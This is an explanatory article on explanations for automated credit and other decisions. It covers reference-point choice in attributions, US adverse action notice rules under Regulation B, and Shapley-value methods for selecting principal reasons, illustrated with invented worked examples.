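# What Counts as a Good Explanation for an Automated Decision

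## What an explanation of an automated decision is, and whom it serves

An automated decision is a decision about a person that a computer model makes or that rests largely on the model's output. Banks use such models to grant or refuse loans, hospitals use them to identify patients at risk, and courts use them to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The law often entitles the person affected to some explanation, but it is much less clear what that explanation has to contain.

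Suppose a bank refuses Ruth a loan because of a computer score, and she asks why. The bank could give her three answers, which can all be true at once. It could say that her score was under the minimum, which is the rule it applied. It could say that her credit history is short, which sets her apart from the people it usually approves. Or it could say that she would have got the loan with lower card balances, which tells her what she would have had to change. Giving her only one of these answers would not be lying, but what she did next would depend a good deal on which one she got.

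### A model with two factors

The arithmetic behind the refusal can be simple. In this example, which uses fictional figures, the bank's model has two factors, though real credit models use many more. A factor, called a "feature" in the technical literature, is one item of information about the applicant. The two here are the length of Ruth's credit history in years and her card utilization, which is the share of her total card limit that she currently owes. The model is the rule that turns these factors into a score. Everyone starts with 500 points, gains 10 for each year of history and loses 2 for each percentage point of utilization. Ruth has 3 years of history and 60% utilization, so she scores 500 + 30 − 120 = 410. That is 40 points below the cut-off of 450, the lowest score the bank approves.

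Every possible applicant can be plotted as a dot on a graph with years of history along the bottom and utilization up the side. The dots that score exactly 450, such as 3 years with 40% utilization or 7 years with 60%, form a sloping line. This line is the decision boundary, the set of all combinations of factor values that lie exactly at the cut-off. Applicants on or below it get the loan, and Ruth's dot is above it. She could reach the line by cutting her utilization from 60% to 40%, which moves her dot straight down, by waiting four years, which moves it straight across, or by some mixture of the two.

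In real life, changing one feature can also change another. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) give a similar example in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, using income and length of employment. Their applicant takes a better-paid job to raise his income, but this cuts his length of employment, and he is still rejected.

The graph accounts for two of Ruth's answers, but not for the one about her short history, because three years is short only compared with someone else's history. The reference point is the real or invented applicant, or the group average, with which the bank compares her. Suppose the bank uses its average approved customer, who has 12 years of history, 45% utilization and a score of 530. Ruth trails by 120 points, 90 from history and 30 from utilization, so her history is the main reason. Numbers like these, which assign part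 of a score or of a difference between two scores to one factor, are called attributions. If the bank instead uses a customer who was only just approved, with 4 years of history, 45% utilization and a score of 450, Ruth trails by 40 points, 10 from history and 30 from utilization. The main reason is now her card balances, although neither Ruth nor the model has changed.

Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, describe the same difficulty with salary. Deleting a salary can't show what it contributed to a loan decision, because the model only accepts applicants who have one. Someone has to substitute another salary, and it is unclear how to choose it. They connect this with Tim Miller's review of work in philosophy and psychology, which found that people almost always ask why one thing happened rather than another that they had expected. Ruth's question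 leaves this comparison unstated ("rather than my neighbour, who got the loan?"), and whoever picks the reference point chooses the comparison for her.

Ruth's bank uses an interpretable model, one simple enough that its own points serve as the explanation. Many lenders and hospitals use models far too complex to read that way, so they rely on post-hoc explanations, which a separate calculation produces afterward. A post-hoc explanation may misdescribe the model, which is hardly a concern in Ruth's case. How accurately an explanation describes what the model did with a person's data is usually called its faithfulness.

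### Explaining the model, explaining the decision, justifying the decision

An explanation can describe a model in general or a single decision. "500 points, plus 10 a year, minus 2 per point of utilization, cut-off 450" describes the model and applies to every applicant. "You scored 410, and your utilization took off 120 points" explains the decision about Ruth. With a model this small, anyone who has the formula and Ruth's data can work out the explanation of her decision. Mittelstadt and colleagues point out that a simplified description of a complex model can be reliable around a single case but misleading about the model as a whole. An applicant who has a good explanation of her own refusal may therefore still know very little about how the bank treats other people.

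Justifying a decision is different from explaining it. *Record Sufficiency* (2026), a paper on what records a decision-maker should keep, adopts Tajouri and colleagues' distinction between an explanation, which describes how the decision came about, and a justification, which gives grounds for accepting it. Suppose that Ruth's bank also deducted 40 points because she was over 55, in a country whose law bars lenders from using age. A letter reporting that deduction would explain the decision accurately and clearly, but it would also be strong evidence that the decision was unlawful.

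Writers disagree about what needs justifying. Huang and Grote (2026) argue in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* that justification concerns the use of the model on the whole population, and that developers and institutions must show that the model is reliable and fair. The individual has a narrower concern, which is whether the model got her own case wrong. It may well have done so even if it is right about 95% of people. *Two Means to an End Goal* (2025), on AI in the public sector, considers both levels because they lead to different complaints. A person who finds the decision about her unacceptable takes it up with an official, while people who think the system should not be in use at all have to challenge the institution, usually as a group.

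In *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, Górski (2026) objects to separating explanation from justification, at least as a reading of European law. He argues that a lender who gives a consumer a technical account of her credit score but no legal reasons complies formally without helping her, so "explanation" in the statutes should cover justification too. That may be right about what lenders owe their customers. But it is an awkward way to use the word, because an unlawful decision also has an explanation, and the person affected needs that explanation more than most people do.

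### Purposes

The simplest use of an explanation is to catch a mistake in the data. A model may calculate correctly from an incorrect record, in which case the applicant mostly needs to see the record.

An explanation can also help a person get a better decision next time, which the literature calls recourse. Ruth wants to know what to change, by how much, and whether she can change it at all. She might also contest the decision to get the loan she was denied. According to *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026), a person seeking recourse accepts that the decision was right and tries to change the facts behind it, while a person contesting it holds that it was wrong on the facts as they stand.

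Freiesleben and colleagues then ask what evidence ought to make a bank reverse itself by its own standards. The bank would like to know whether Ruth will repay. It can't observe that, so it estimates a probability from her factors and refuses anyone below a threshold. They identify three kinds of evidence that should undo such a refusal:

- the bank had wrong data about her;
- other models, with just as much support behind them, give a different answer in her case;
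- some fact that the model never took into account overrides its estimate.

An ordinary list of important factors supplies none of these directly, so they think the usual explanation tools help people contesting decisions less than the tools' advocates have supposed. But their analysis takes the bank's own aims for granted, so someone who thinks the bank is using a factor it has no right to use needs something else.

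A person who suspects discrimination needs an explanation that helps expose it, so she wants to know whether race, sex or age affected the decision. Explanations meant for recourse should leave these traits out, since nobody can act on advice to change them. Barocas and colleagues warn that an explanation built around the easiest change could hide the fact that a decision depended largely on race, and could leave the applicant believing that the outcome had been within her control.

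Some explanations are for people who are not the subject of the decision. A doctor who receives a suggested diagnosis, for example, has to decide whether to accept it. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) uses this example to show why faithfulness matters. The doctor is checking whether the diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence, and an inaccurate explanation could lead the doctor to trust it on the wrong grounds. In its guidance, Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), adds auditors and the staff who must pass a decision on to the person affected, and notes that each group may need a different level of detail. The ICO's *What goes into an explanation?* lists six types of explanation, of which only the "rationale" is chiefly about why the model produced its result.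 The others cover who is responsible, what data went in, fairness, safety and performance, and the effects on people.

The people who build explanation tools have mostly had users in mind other than those affected by the decisions. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project in which they had used such a tool. Twenty named increasing trust as a main goal, 18 named debugging the model, and three named compliance with regulations. The sample is small and probably over-represents enthusiasts, but the result fits with how poorly some of these tools suit a refused borrower. The goal of increasing trust can also create a conflict, because a lender may want the applicant to feel satisfied while she wants to know whether something went wrong. Mittelstadt and colleagues note that the party choosing the explanation can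 use the choice to discourage a challenge.

An explanation given in good faith can be very good for one of these purposes and useless for another. Suppose the credit bureau has lost track of Ruth's oldest account, and her history is really 11 years long. Her score should have been 500 + 110 − 120 = 490, comfortably above the cut-off. The bank tells her that cutting her utilization to 40% would have brought approval. This is precise and true of the model, and if she follows the advice and nothing else changes, she will get her loan. But she will have paid down her cards to get a loan she already qualified for, and the advice gave her no reason to check the incorrect entry. Being told "Your credit history is short" would have led her straight to the error, even though it suggests nothing she can do this year.

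Huang and Grote make the same point about a mortgage applicant whose bank has her debt-to-income ratio wrong. Such errors are more or less random, so nobody can choose in advance the explanation that will reveal them. Their remedy, which requires no explanation, is for the bank to show her the record and ask whether it is correct.

### What the law and the mathematics leave open

Lenders, hospitals and courts have to explain decisions anyway, and they do so with two things missing.

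No statute defines a good explanation mathematically. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the European Union's data protection regulation, the GDPR, requires "meaningful information about the logic involved", and its AI Act refers to "clear and meaningful explanations". Neither phrase specifies what an engineer should compute. American credit law requires lenders to state the principal reasons for a refusal, meaning the few factors that mattered most, but Barocas and colleagues find no precise definition of a principal reason in the statutes or the regulation. The official commentary suggests two ways to pick the reasons but requires neither. The British guidance is far more detailed, but the ICO's *Part 1 The basics of explaining AI* describes it as "not a statutory code of practice". The vagueness has some merit. Legislators often leave a term open so that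 courts and regulators can interpret it later, and Barocas and colleagues caution that a formula could make a concept that the law left ambiguous seem precise.

Researchers have not settled on a mathematical criterion that the law could borrow either, though they have many candidates. Moshkovitz and colleagues consider the counterfactual explanation a model of clarity because it has a definite target, a change in the person's data that would have reversed the decision. But such clarity is unusual. They had a language model answer set questions about 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences, and its answers matched their own in 88% of a small sample. About 77% of the papers proposed a new method, but only 11% formally defined what an explanation was supposed to achieve. In their survey, 15 of the 34 respondents said they did not know how to check an explanation's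 quality.

Accuracy is only one of the requirements for an explanation. *Explanation Beyond Intuition* (2025) defines an explanation as a representation of a model in some language, for some audience and some purpose. It counts a model as explainable only if the representation is accurate, the audience can understand it and the purpose is met. A formula might be enough to check accuracy, but not to determine who the audience is.

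Even accuracy is hard to define. Shanklin and colleagues show that three published measures of faithfulness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. They don't conclude that two of the measures must be mistaken, because the explanations themselves can be ambiguous. An explanation that names Ruth's history and her card balances might mean that the refusal depended on those factors, or that those factors were enough to produce it whatever else was in her file. One of these claims can be true while the other is false. On their account, there is no single fact to measure faithfulness against until somebody decides which claim the bank was making.

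## The American credit denial notice

If Ruth's bank is American, it owes her reasons for the refusal. Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974 to stop lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status. In 1976 it extended the law to race, color, religion, national origin, age and income from public assistance, and required lenders to give reasons when they turn someone down. Regulation B sets out the detailed federal rules for applying the Act. The Federal Reserve Board wrote it, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) has been responsible for it since 2011. The bureau gives much of this history in its 2026 amendments, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)*.

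The duty applies whenever a lender takes "adverse action". The CFPB's *Part 1002*, the codified text of Regulation B, defines that term as refusing an application, refusing to raise a credit limit, or closing an account or worsening its terms, unless the lender does the same to nearly all accounts of that kind. The duty is the same whether a loan officer or a scoring system decides. Once the application is complete, the lender has 30 days to notify the applicant. The lender can either include the reasons or tell her she has a right to ask for them.

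The CFPB gave two purposes for the notice in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), citing the Senate's report on the 1976 law. The first is to prevent and identify discrimination, since a lender that has to state its reasons should find it harder to hide a bad one. The second is to educate applicants, who can then work on their credit or get the lender to fix a mistake. So one notice is supposed to help with recourse, data errors and discrimination, though it may contain only four short phrases.

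A second federal law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, overlaps with the first. It covers anyone who acts against a person on the basis of a credit report, including landlords, insurers and employers. If they used a credit score, they must disclose it along with the "key factors", which the statute defines as the elements that hurt this individual's score, "listed in the order of their importance". They can generally list no more than four, or five if one is the number of times that lenders and others have asked for the person's report.

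Key factors and principal reasons can look alike, but giving one does not satisfy the duty to give the other. Suppose the bank buys Ruth's credit score from an outside company and finds it good enough, but refuses her because her income is too low for the loan. The key factors in her score might be a short credit history and high card balances. Those factors would accurately explain the score, but not why the bank refused her.

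### What a lender has to disclose

Regulation B requires the statement to be specific and to give the principal reason or reasons. A lender can't simply cite its internal standards or tell the applicant that she failed to reach a qualifying score. Ruth's bank would break the rule if it told her only that she scored 410 and needed 450.

The regulation doesn't define "principal," so most of the guidance available to lenders is in the official commentary. The CFPB explains in the commentary's introduction that a lender that follows the commentary in good faith has a defense against civil liability, so lenders have good reason to treat it as law. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9* covers reasons for refusal.

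The notice's strictest requirements concern accuracy. The reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender that used a scoring system may name only factors the system scored, and it must name every factor that was a principal reason. It must do so even if the applicant will not see what a factor, such as the CFPB's example of "age of automobile", has to do with repaying a loan.

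Shanklin and colleagues read the regulatory text and the purposes of the legislation together as requiring faithful explanations. Part of that requirement is easy to check when the lender uses a scorecard, because Regulation B makes lenders keep records of applications and an examiner can look up whether the lender scored the factor it named. It is harder to check whether the lender left out a principal reason, because someone first has to decide which reasons were principal.

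The lender does not have to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". Applicants can usually guess what was wrong in that case, but someone who reads "age of automobile" may not know whether her car was too old or too new. Allowing the lender to leave this out is hard to reconcile with the educational purpose.

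Lenders do not have to give a fixed number of reasons, although the CFPB considers that more than four are "not likely to be helpful". It cites no evidence for that figure, which can conflict with the ban on leaving reasons out. If a lender refused credit because of seven factors of about equal weight, it would have to either send a list that the CFPB thinks too long to help or break the ban. On a plain reading, it should list all seven, because the ban is a rule and the figure of four is only advice.

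Many lenders combine a score with a person's judgment, and the reasons they give must come from whichever stage the applicant failed. If she passes the scoring and a loan officer then turns her down, the reasons must be things in her file that the officer actually reviewed, even if the system had scored some of the same things. If her score falls in a gray band between approval and refusal and the officer then refuses her, the lender must draw reasons from both stages, and the advice to list no more than four applies to the combined list. Some lenders also refuse automatically on a single ground, such as a bankruptcy, and must then disclose that ground. Because one fact settled the decision, the lender doesn't have to work out which reasons were the main ones or whom to compare the applicant with.

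### One refusal, three notices

When a lender denies credit using a scoring system, the CFPB largely lets the lender decide how to select the reasons it gives the applicant. The CFPB's commentary suggests two methods but requires neither. Both identify the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below a group's average. One method uses the average for all applicants, and the other uses the average for only those whose total score was at or slightly above the passing score. The CFPB also accepts any other method that produces results "substantially similar" to either of these, but it doesn't define that phrase.

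The scoring industry also uses a method called "points below maximum", which needs no comparison group. The lender subtracts the applicant's points on each factor from the maximum for that factor, and names the factors with the largest gaps.

Suppose Daniel applies to a lender whose scorecard has four factors and a passing score of 180. He scores 145, and the lender refuses him. The table gives invented figures for his points and the three possible reference points, with his shortfall on each factor in parentheses.

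| Factor | Daniel | Maximum | Average of all applicants | Average near the passing score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 60 | 90 (30) | 82 (22) | 72 (12) |
| Card utilization | 40 | 75 (35) | 55 (15) | 64 (24) |
| Length of history | 20 | 70 (50) | 38 (18) | 25 (5) |
| Inquiries | 25 | 30 (5) | 20 (none) | 21 (none) |
| Total | 145 | 265 (120) | 195 (50) | 182 (37) |

If the lender gives two reasons, it will tell Daniel one of the following:

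- measured against the maximum, length of history and card utilization;
- measured against all applicants, payment history and length of history;
- measured against applicants near the passing score, card utilization and payment history.

As in Ruth's case, the three notices differ only in their reference point. The commentary doesn't require the lender to tell him which comparison it used, so he cannot know that the other two notices were possible.

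What Daniel does next may depend on which comparison the lender uses. He needs 35 more points, and he could gain exactly 35 by paying down his card balances far enough, which would get him the loan. A perfect payment record would add only 30 and leave him at 175. A long credit history could add as many as 50 points, but he would have to wait years for it. Card utilization is the only factor that he could fix fairly quickly and that would be enough by itself, but it is missing from the notice that compares him with all applicants. That comparison is one of the two that the CFPB describes, so a lender that used it in good faith would have followed the commentary.

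Each of the three comparisons has some merit. Comparing Daniel with all applicants shows what is unusual about him, which is mainly his payment record. Comparing him with applicants near the passing score shows what separates him from people who were only just approved. In this example, they also have short histories, but they use their cards much less. This comparison looks like the best of the three if the aim is to help him qualify.

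Points below maximum is a stable measure because it uses no averages that can go out of date, but the size of a gap depends heavily on how many points the lender has assigned to the factor. An applicant who was exactly average on everything would score 195 and pass, but she would still lose 32 points on length of history, more than on anything else. The average applicant near the passing score loses 45 there. So this lender would probably give length of history as a reason in a large share of its notices, which would be true each time but would tell most applicants little about themselves. Daniel does lose 50 points on length of history, though, and comparing him with people near the passing score hides this because nearly all of them have the same weakness.

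The averages can also change the reasons. The CFPB allows lenders to calculate them either while developing the system or while using it. When Daniel is compared with all applicants, length of history ranks second, only 3 points ahead of card utilization. If the average for card utilization had been 59 instead of 55, his notice would have listed card utilization instead of length of history, even if nothing about him or the scoring had changed.

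It is also unclear whether the points-below-maximum method counts as "substantially similar" to the two official methods. In Daniel's case, it shares one of its two reasons with each of them, which is as many as they share with each other. A lender could answer that one applicant proves nothing, and that a fair test would count how often the methods agree across thousands of past refusals. That seems right, but the CFPB has not said how much agreement would be enough.

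A list of three reasons would help Daniel, because every method would then give him payment history, card utilization and length of history. Each method would put them in a different order, but the commentary has no rule about order. With four reasons, the points-below-maximum method would oddly add inquiries, on which he does better than the average applicant. Real scorecards usually have more than four factors, so three reasons won't generally be enough to make the methods agree.

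The ban on leaving out a principal reason is therefore weaker than it sounds. Card utilization is one of Daniel's two main reasons under only two of the three comparisons, so the lender's choice of comparison determines whether it may omit that reason. Anyone who has the scorecard can redo the sums, because each factor has its own points and the shortfall is found by subtracting. But in a machine-learning model, the effect of one factor can depend on the values of the others, so the lender needs a further method to get numbers it can compare.

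### Complex models and the sample checklist

The Federal Reserve Board adopted the official commentary in 1985, well before machine learning reached consumer lending. In May 2022, the CFPB confirmed in Circular 2022-03 that the duty to give reasons applies equally when lenders use complex algorithms. A lender that doesn't understand its own "black-box" model well enough to give specific reasons is not exempt.

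The circular of September 2023 dealt with lenders' use of the CFPB's sample notices, which include a checklist of common reasons for denial. A lender whose model uses unusual data may be inclined to tick the closest box. Regulation B already ruled this out, since a lender does not comply by "simply checking the closest identifiable factor listed". It has to change the form, or tick "other" and write in the real reason.

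The CFPB gave some examples. If a lender refuses an applicant because a model counted her profession against her, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be an adequate reason, even if the lender believes her profession matters only as a sign of her future earnings. If a lender cuts a customer's credit limit because of where he shops, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague, and the lender would likely have to disclose details such as the type of shop, its location or the goods he bought. In 2008 the Federal Trade Commission, the main federal consumer protection agency, alleged that the card company CompuCredit had limited customers' credit lines partly because they used their cards at places such as pawn shops and nightclubs.

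The commentary excuses lenders from saying how a factor counted, and the circular did not require them to. The CFPB reasoned that this may make it even more important for lenders to identify the factor exactly. An applicant who learns that her profession was the reason will still not know why it counted against her, but she will know what to object to, which she would not have known from "insufficient projected income". The CFPB added that using a factor may be unlawful even if the lender discloses it accurately.

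The CFPB withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025, in a notice in the Federal Register (2025). The notice withdrew nearly 70 documents in all, according to *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining*, a running list kept by the law firm Morgan Lewis. The bureau gave general reasons for the withdrawal. It wanted to issue guidance only where it was necessary and reduced the burden on companies, it was cutting back its own enforcement, and it thought that nobody had a strong claim to rely on documents that were never binding. It did say that much of its past guidance had strayed from the statutes, but its examples concerned fees for account information and advances on wages, not credit denials. It also called the withdrawal "not necessarily final".

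The two circulars were statements of policy and never imposed requirements on lenders, so their loss has a limited legal effect on the notice. The statute, regulation and official commentary they relied on stayed in force, including the rule against ticking the nearest box. But lenders and applicants lost the CFPB's view of how those rules apply to professions, shopping habits and black-box models. A lender could now argue that "purchasing history" is specific enough, and a court would have to settle the point without the circular.

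Enforcement is probably the greater loss, since the CFPB announced it would limit its own work to what statutes require. Other federal regulators and state attorneys general can still act, and some states, including Colorado, have passed their own laws on automated decisions.

### The 2026 rule

The CFPB then changed Regulation B itself. A final rule issued in April 2026, and in force since July 21, 2026, removed the "effects test". Under this test, also called disparate impact, a lending practice that looked neutral could be unlawful discrimination if it fell disproportionately on a protected group, even if the lender meant no harm. Such a practice was allowed only if it met a legitimate business need that the lender could not reasonably meet as well in a less harmful way. The amended text states that the Act does not provide for such a test. A neutral factor can still be unlawful, but only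 if the lender designed or applied it as a stand-in for a protected trait, intending to advantage or disadvantage people because of that trait. The rule also narrowed the ban on discouraging people from applying for credit and restricted special lending programs for disadvantaged groups. The bureau received about 64,500 comments on its proposal and adopted it unchanged.

The duty to give reasons remains intact because the rule does not amend Section 1002.9, which contains it. In *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group that strongly opposes the rule, lists adverse action notices among the parts that "remain untouched."

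Even so, the rule affects what an applicant can do with her notice. Suppose a lender's notices keep citing where customers shop, and most recipients are Black. Before July 2026, they could have argued under Regulation B that the factor had a discriminatory effect and no adequate business need. The notices would not have proved this, because proof requires figures on the lender's other applicants, but they would have identified the factor to investigate. Now the recipients have to show what the lender intended, and a short phrase naming a factor is poor evidence of intent.

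The Senate report that the CFPB cited for the purposes of the notice is also the one the Federal Reserve Board relied on for the effects test, and both citations include the same page. In 2026 the bureau rejected the report as support for the effects test because it found no language about effects in the Act itself. That argument does not apply to the notice, because the Act explicitly requires stating specific reasons.

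People who suspect discrimination have other legal options. NCLC says that the Fair Housing Act still allows claims based on effects for mortgages, that some state laws may allow them for other loans, and that courts could reject the CFPB's reading of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Two lawsuits also challenge the rule itself. The National Fair Housing Alliance sued in Washington before the rule took effect, and on October 29, 2026 the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued in Boston's federal district court, according to Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. If either suit succeeds, the effects test could return to Regulation B. Neither suit concerns the notice, so lenders will still owe applicants like Daniel their principal reasons, and will still choose the comparison that produces those reasons.

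## A bank's method for finding the reasons behind a machine-learning denial

The subtraction that produced Daniel's reasons doesn't work for a model in which high card balances count heavily against applicants with short credit histories but hardly at all against those with long ones. In *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022) proposed a way to get comparable numbers from such a model. They worked in model risk at the American bank Wells Fargo, which later filed a patent application for the procedure, according to Shanklin and colleagues.

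The lender first picks a reference point, an applicant whom the model would approve. It then measures how much riskier the model rates the refused applicant and divides that difference among the factors. The factors with the largest shares become the principal reasons. Two lenders with the same model would divide the difference the same way, but they could pick very different reference points.

### Dividing the difference

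The model estimates each applicant's probability of default, and the lender refuses anyone above a cut-off. Nair and colleagues compare applicants by their log-odds of default. The odds are the probability of default divided by the probability of no default, and the log-odds are their natural logarithm. A 50% probability means odds of 1 and log-odds of 0, while a 20% probability means odds of 0.25 and log-odds of −1.39. Higher log-odds mean more risk. Statisticians usually fit credit models on this scale, where the factors' effects tend to combine more simply than on the probability scale.

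Suppose Ruth's bank replaces its scorecard with a machine-learning model and refuses anyone whose predicted probability of default is above 10%, or −2.2 in log-odds. Ruth still has 3 years of credit history and 60% utilization. The bank compares her with an approved applicant who has 12 years and 30%. To work out how much each factor contributes to the difference in their scores, it runs the model on both applicants and on the two possible mixtures of their data: 3 years with 30%, and 12 years with 60%. The figures are invented.

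| History | Utilization | Log-odds of default | Probability of default |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years (Ruth's) | 60% (Ruth's) | −1.0 | 27% |
| 12 years | 60% (Ruth's) | −2.6 | 7% |
| 3 years (Ruth's) | 30% | −2.4 | 8% |
| 12 years | 30% | −3.0 | 5% |

Ruth is 2.0 above the reference point. If the bank changes her history first, her log-odds fall by 1.6, and changing her utilization afterward takes off the remaining 0.4. If it changes utilization first, that takes off 1.4 and leaves 0.6 for history. Both calculations account for the whole difference, but the first makes history the main reason and the second makes utilization the main reason. Since nothing favors one order over the other, Nair and colleagues take the average. With D for the declined applicant's values, A for the approved applicant's values and f for the model's log-odds, the share of factor 1 is

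E₁ = ½ [f(D₁, D₂) − f(A₁, D₂)] + ½ [f(D₁, A₂) − f(A₁, A₂)]

For Ruth's history, this gives half of 1.6 plus half of 0.6, or 1.1. The matching formula for utilization gives 0.9, and the two shares add up to 2.0.

The averaging also splits an interaction, which is an effect that depends on two factors at once, equally between those factors. In the same example, starting from the reference point, a short history alone adds 0.6 and high utilization alone adds 0.4. Together they add 2.0, so the remaining 1.0 comes from the combination, and each factor receives 0.5 of it. In a model without interactions, both orders give the same shares, and the procedure reduces to the kind of subtraction that Daniel's lender did.

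Three factors can be ordered in six ways, and each factor's share is its average effect over all six. This share is the Shapley value, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, who worked out in 1953 how players in a cooperative game could divide their joint winnings. He proved that only this division meets several conditions that seem fair, including that the shares add up to the total. The version that uses a single fixed reference point is the baseline Shapley value. It requires the model's output for every possible mixture of the two applicants, which means 8 outputs for three factors and about a million for twenty, which Nair and colleagues still consider manageable.

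Some of those mixtures describe people who could not exist. If the model uses card balance, credit limit and utilization as separate factors, the calculation will at some point combine one applicant's balance and limit with the other's utilization, even though balance and limit determine utilization. The model's predictions for such cases are unreliable. Nair and colleagues therefore recommend grouping strongly correlated factors and switching each group as a unit.

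According to FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models* (2026), a guide to current practice in consumer lending, lenders most commonly seem to work in the opposite order, calculating a share for each factor separately and then combining the factors into broader reasons. The two approaches can give different totals. For one refused applicant in Nair and colleagues' example, three measures of overdue debt have separate shares that add up to 4.55, but a joint share of 4.48. The share for the length of the applicant's credit history is 1.57 under the separate method and 1.79 under the joint one. These two reasons keep the same ranking here, but in other cases it could change.

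### The Wells Fargo example

Nair and colleagues tested the procedure on simulated records of 50,000 credit card customers. Their model was a neural network with ten factors, constrained so that, for example, more overdue accounts could never lower the estimated risk. They set the cut-off at a 25% probability of default. Their reference point was an invented customer at the 75th percentile of each factor, a favorable profile with a 1.6% probability of default.

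The first refused applicant had a default probability of 29.4%. After grouping, length of credit history received 59% of the difference and credit inquiries received 36%. A notice based on these shares would list length of credit history first.

But this applicant had only just missed the cut-off. In log-odds, the applicant stood at −0.88, the cut-off at −1.10 and the reference point at −4.12. The applicant needed to improve by only 0.22, but the procedure divided up the full difference of 3.24 between the applicant and the reference point. More than nine-tenths of that difference lay between a barely acceptable customer and an excellent one. The applicant's three inquiries in the past year received a share of 1.01, and each added about a third of a point because the model's response to inquiries was nearly linear. One fewer inquiry would probably have been enough for approval. The notice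 would be accurate in that history accounts for most of the distance from the reference point, but the first reason it gave would be something that only time can fix.

### Choosing the reference point

Nair and colleagues don't defend the 75th percentile as the right choice. Their procedure works with any approved point, and they describe several options.

They describe setting every factor at or near its most favorable value as common practice. This is close to the points-below-maximum method for scorecards. FinRegLab reports that some lenders compare applicants with the maximum score partly because they then don't have to adjust anything when they move the cut-off in response to the economy or competitors. The lender can also explain a single reference point to everyone. The drawback is the same as in the Wells Fargo example, but larger, because the reference point is even further from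 anything the applicant had to achieve. The most favorable value is also not always clear. In FinRegLab's example, a model treats both too little and too much credit as risky, so the best value is somewhere in the middle.

Odd reasons can also come from the model itself. *Comparative Analysis of Machine Learning Credit Risk Model Interpretability* (2021) applied both points below maximum and Shapley values to neural networks. Under both methods, models without constraints on the direction of each factor's effect gave consumers nonsensical explanations, which could harm anyone who acted on them, while constrained models gave sensible reasons. Nair and colleagues also want lenders to constrain their models, and no choice of reference point would make up for a model that raises people's scores for missing payments.

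Nair and colleagues suggest that a percentile such as the median is arguably more reasonable than an extreme. It still gives everyone the same reference point, and it is closer to ordinary customers. But a lender has to check that the model would approve this median person. In *Towards Explainable Deep Learning for Credit Lending* (2018), the model rated both the average applicant in its data and an applicant with no credit history as high risk. Many lenders avoid the problem by drawing their reference group from approved applicants, while some use everyone who applied. FinRegLab notes that lenders who use only approved applicants have to override the software, since many standard Shapley tools use a random sample of the development data by default.

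Nair and colleagues consider the nearest point on the decision boundary the most favorable reference point for the applicant, since it shows the smallest changes that would have brought approval. They also see two problems with it. The lender estimates the boundary from data, and other data would have produced a somewhat different boundary, so a point just inside may not really be inside. Each refused applicant also gets a different reference point, which a lender may find hard to explain to several customers at once.

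Nair and colleagues raise a further difficulty with models built from decision trees, which sort applicants into groups and give everyone in a group the same score. Two almost identical applicants can fall into groups on opposite sides of the cut-off. The difference between their scores stays the same however similar they are, and the researchers think no lender could justify that to an applicant. The jumps in score are smaller in models that combine many trees, which are now common in lending.

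*Towards Explainable Deep Learning for Credit Lending* also objects that an applicant on the boundary has no significance in credit lending. Its example was an applicant with 16 years of history and one delinquency whom the model could not classify either way. The objection seems fair when the boundary is the point where a model is evenly split between two classes. It is much weaker when the boundary is a lender's cut-off, which obviously matters to the people refused for missing it.

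The last option is for the lender to look for the nearest approved point that the applicant could reach by changing only the factors that are much easier to change. Somebody has to decide which factors those are, and such a point may not exist. Luzio (2026), in *Leaf Values as Coordinates*, tested a method that compares each refused applicant with a real accepted one and recommends copying the differences that mattered. On three datasets, nearly all the recommendations would have led to approval if the applicants could have changed anything. But one recommendation told an applicant to raise the average age of her accounts from 38 months to 74, which would have meant opening them three years earlier. When Luzio allowed only feasible changes, 57% of the recommendations would have led to approval, compared with 41% for the strongest competing method.

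Changing only some factors also creates a legal problem for the notice. A factor always receives a share of zero if the applicant and the reference point have the same value for it. If the lender holds a past bankruptcy fixed because the applicant can't undo it, the bankruptcy will receive a share of zero even if it was the main reason for the refusal. FinRegLab points out that lenders may not omit a principal reason just because the applicant can do nothing about it. So this kind of reference point may be useful for advising the applicant, but it is a poor basis for the list of reasons.

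Of these choices, Shanklin and colleagues favor an approved reference point near the boundary because it suits the purpose of the notice. An adverse action notice is supposed to explain why the lender refused an applicant instead of approving her, so the comparison should be with the standard for approval. A close comparison also serves the notice's educational purpose, because an applicant learns more about where she fell short when she is compared with someone who barely qualified than with someone who qualified easily. They find support in the Regulation B commentary, since one of its two methods uses applicants near the passing score.

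The legal part of this argument is the weakest, because the commentary also accepts a comparison with all applicants. Barocas and colleagues had already noted that neither method uses the decision boundary itself. The argument from education is better, as the example of the Wells Fargo applicant who was one inquiry away from approval shows. But an applicant who is checking her file for mistakes may be helped more by learning what is most unusual about it.

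### Typical or similar applicants

Even if lenders agreed to use reference points near the cut-off, they would still have to choose among the many different people who just pass. In *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations*, Albini, Long and colleagues (2021), who worked at the bank J.P. Morgan, argue for choosing those who most resemble the refused applicant. They give the example of a customer with new accounts and no mortgage. If the lender compares her with its average customer, it is comparing her with many homeowners who have much older accounts, and the result may be of little use to her. Albini and colleagues instead calculated Shapley values against the 100 nearest accepted applicants. On three public datasets, and by a measure they designed themselves, their explanations were better than the alternatives at showing people how to reverse a refusal.

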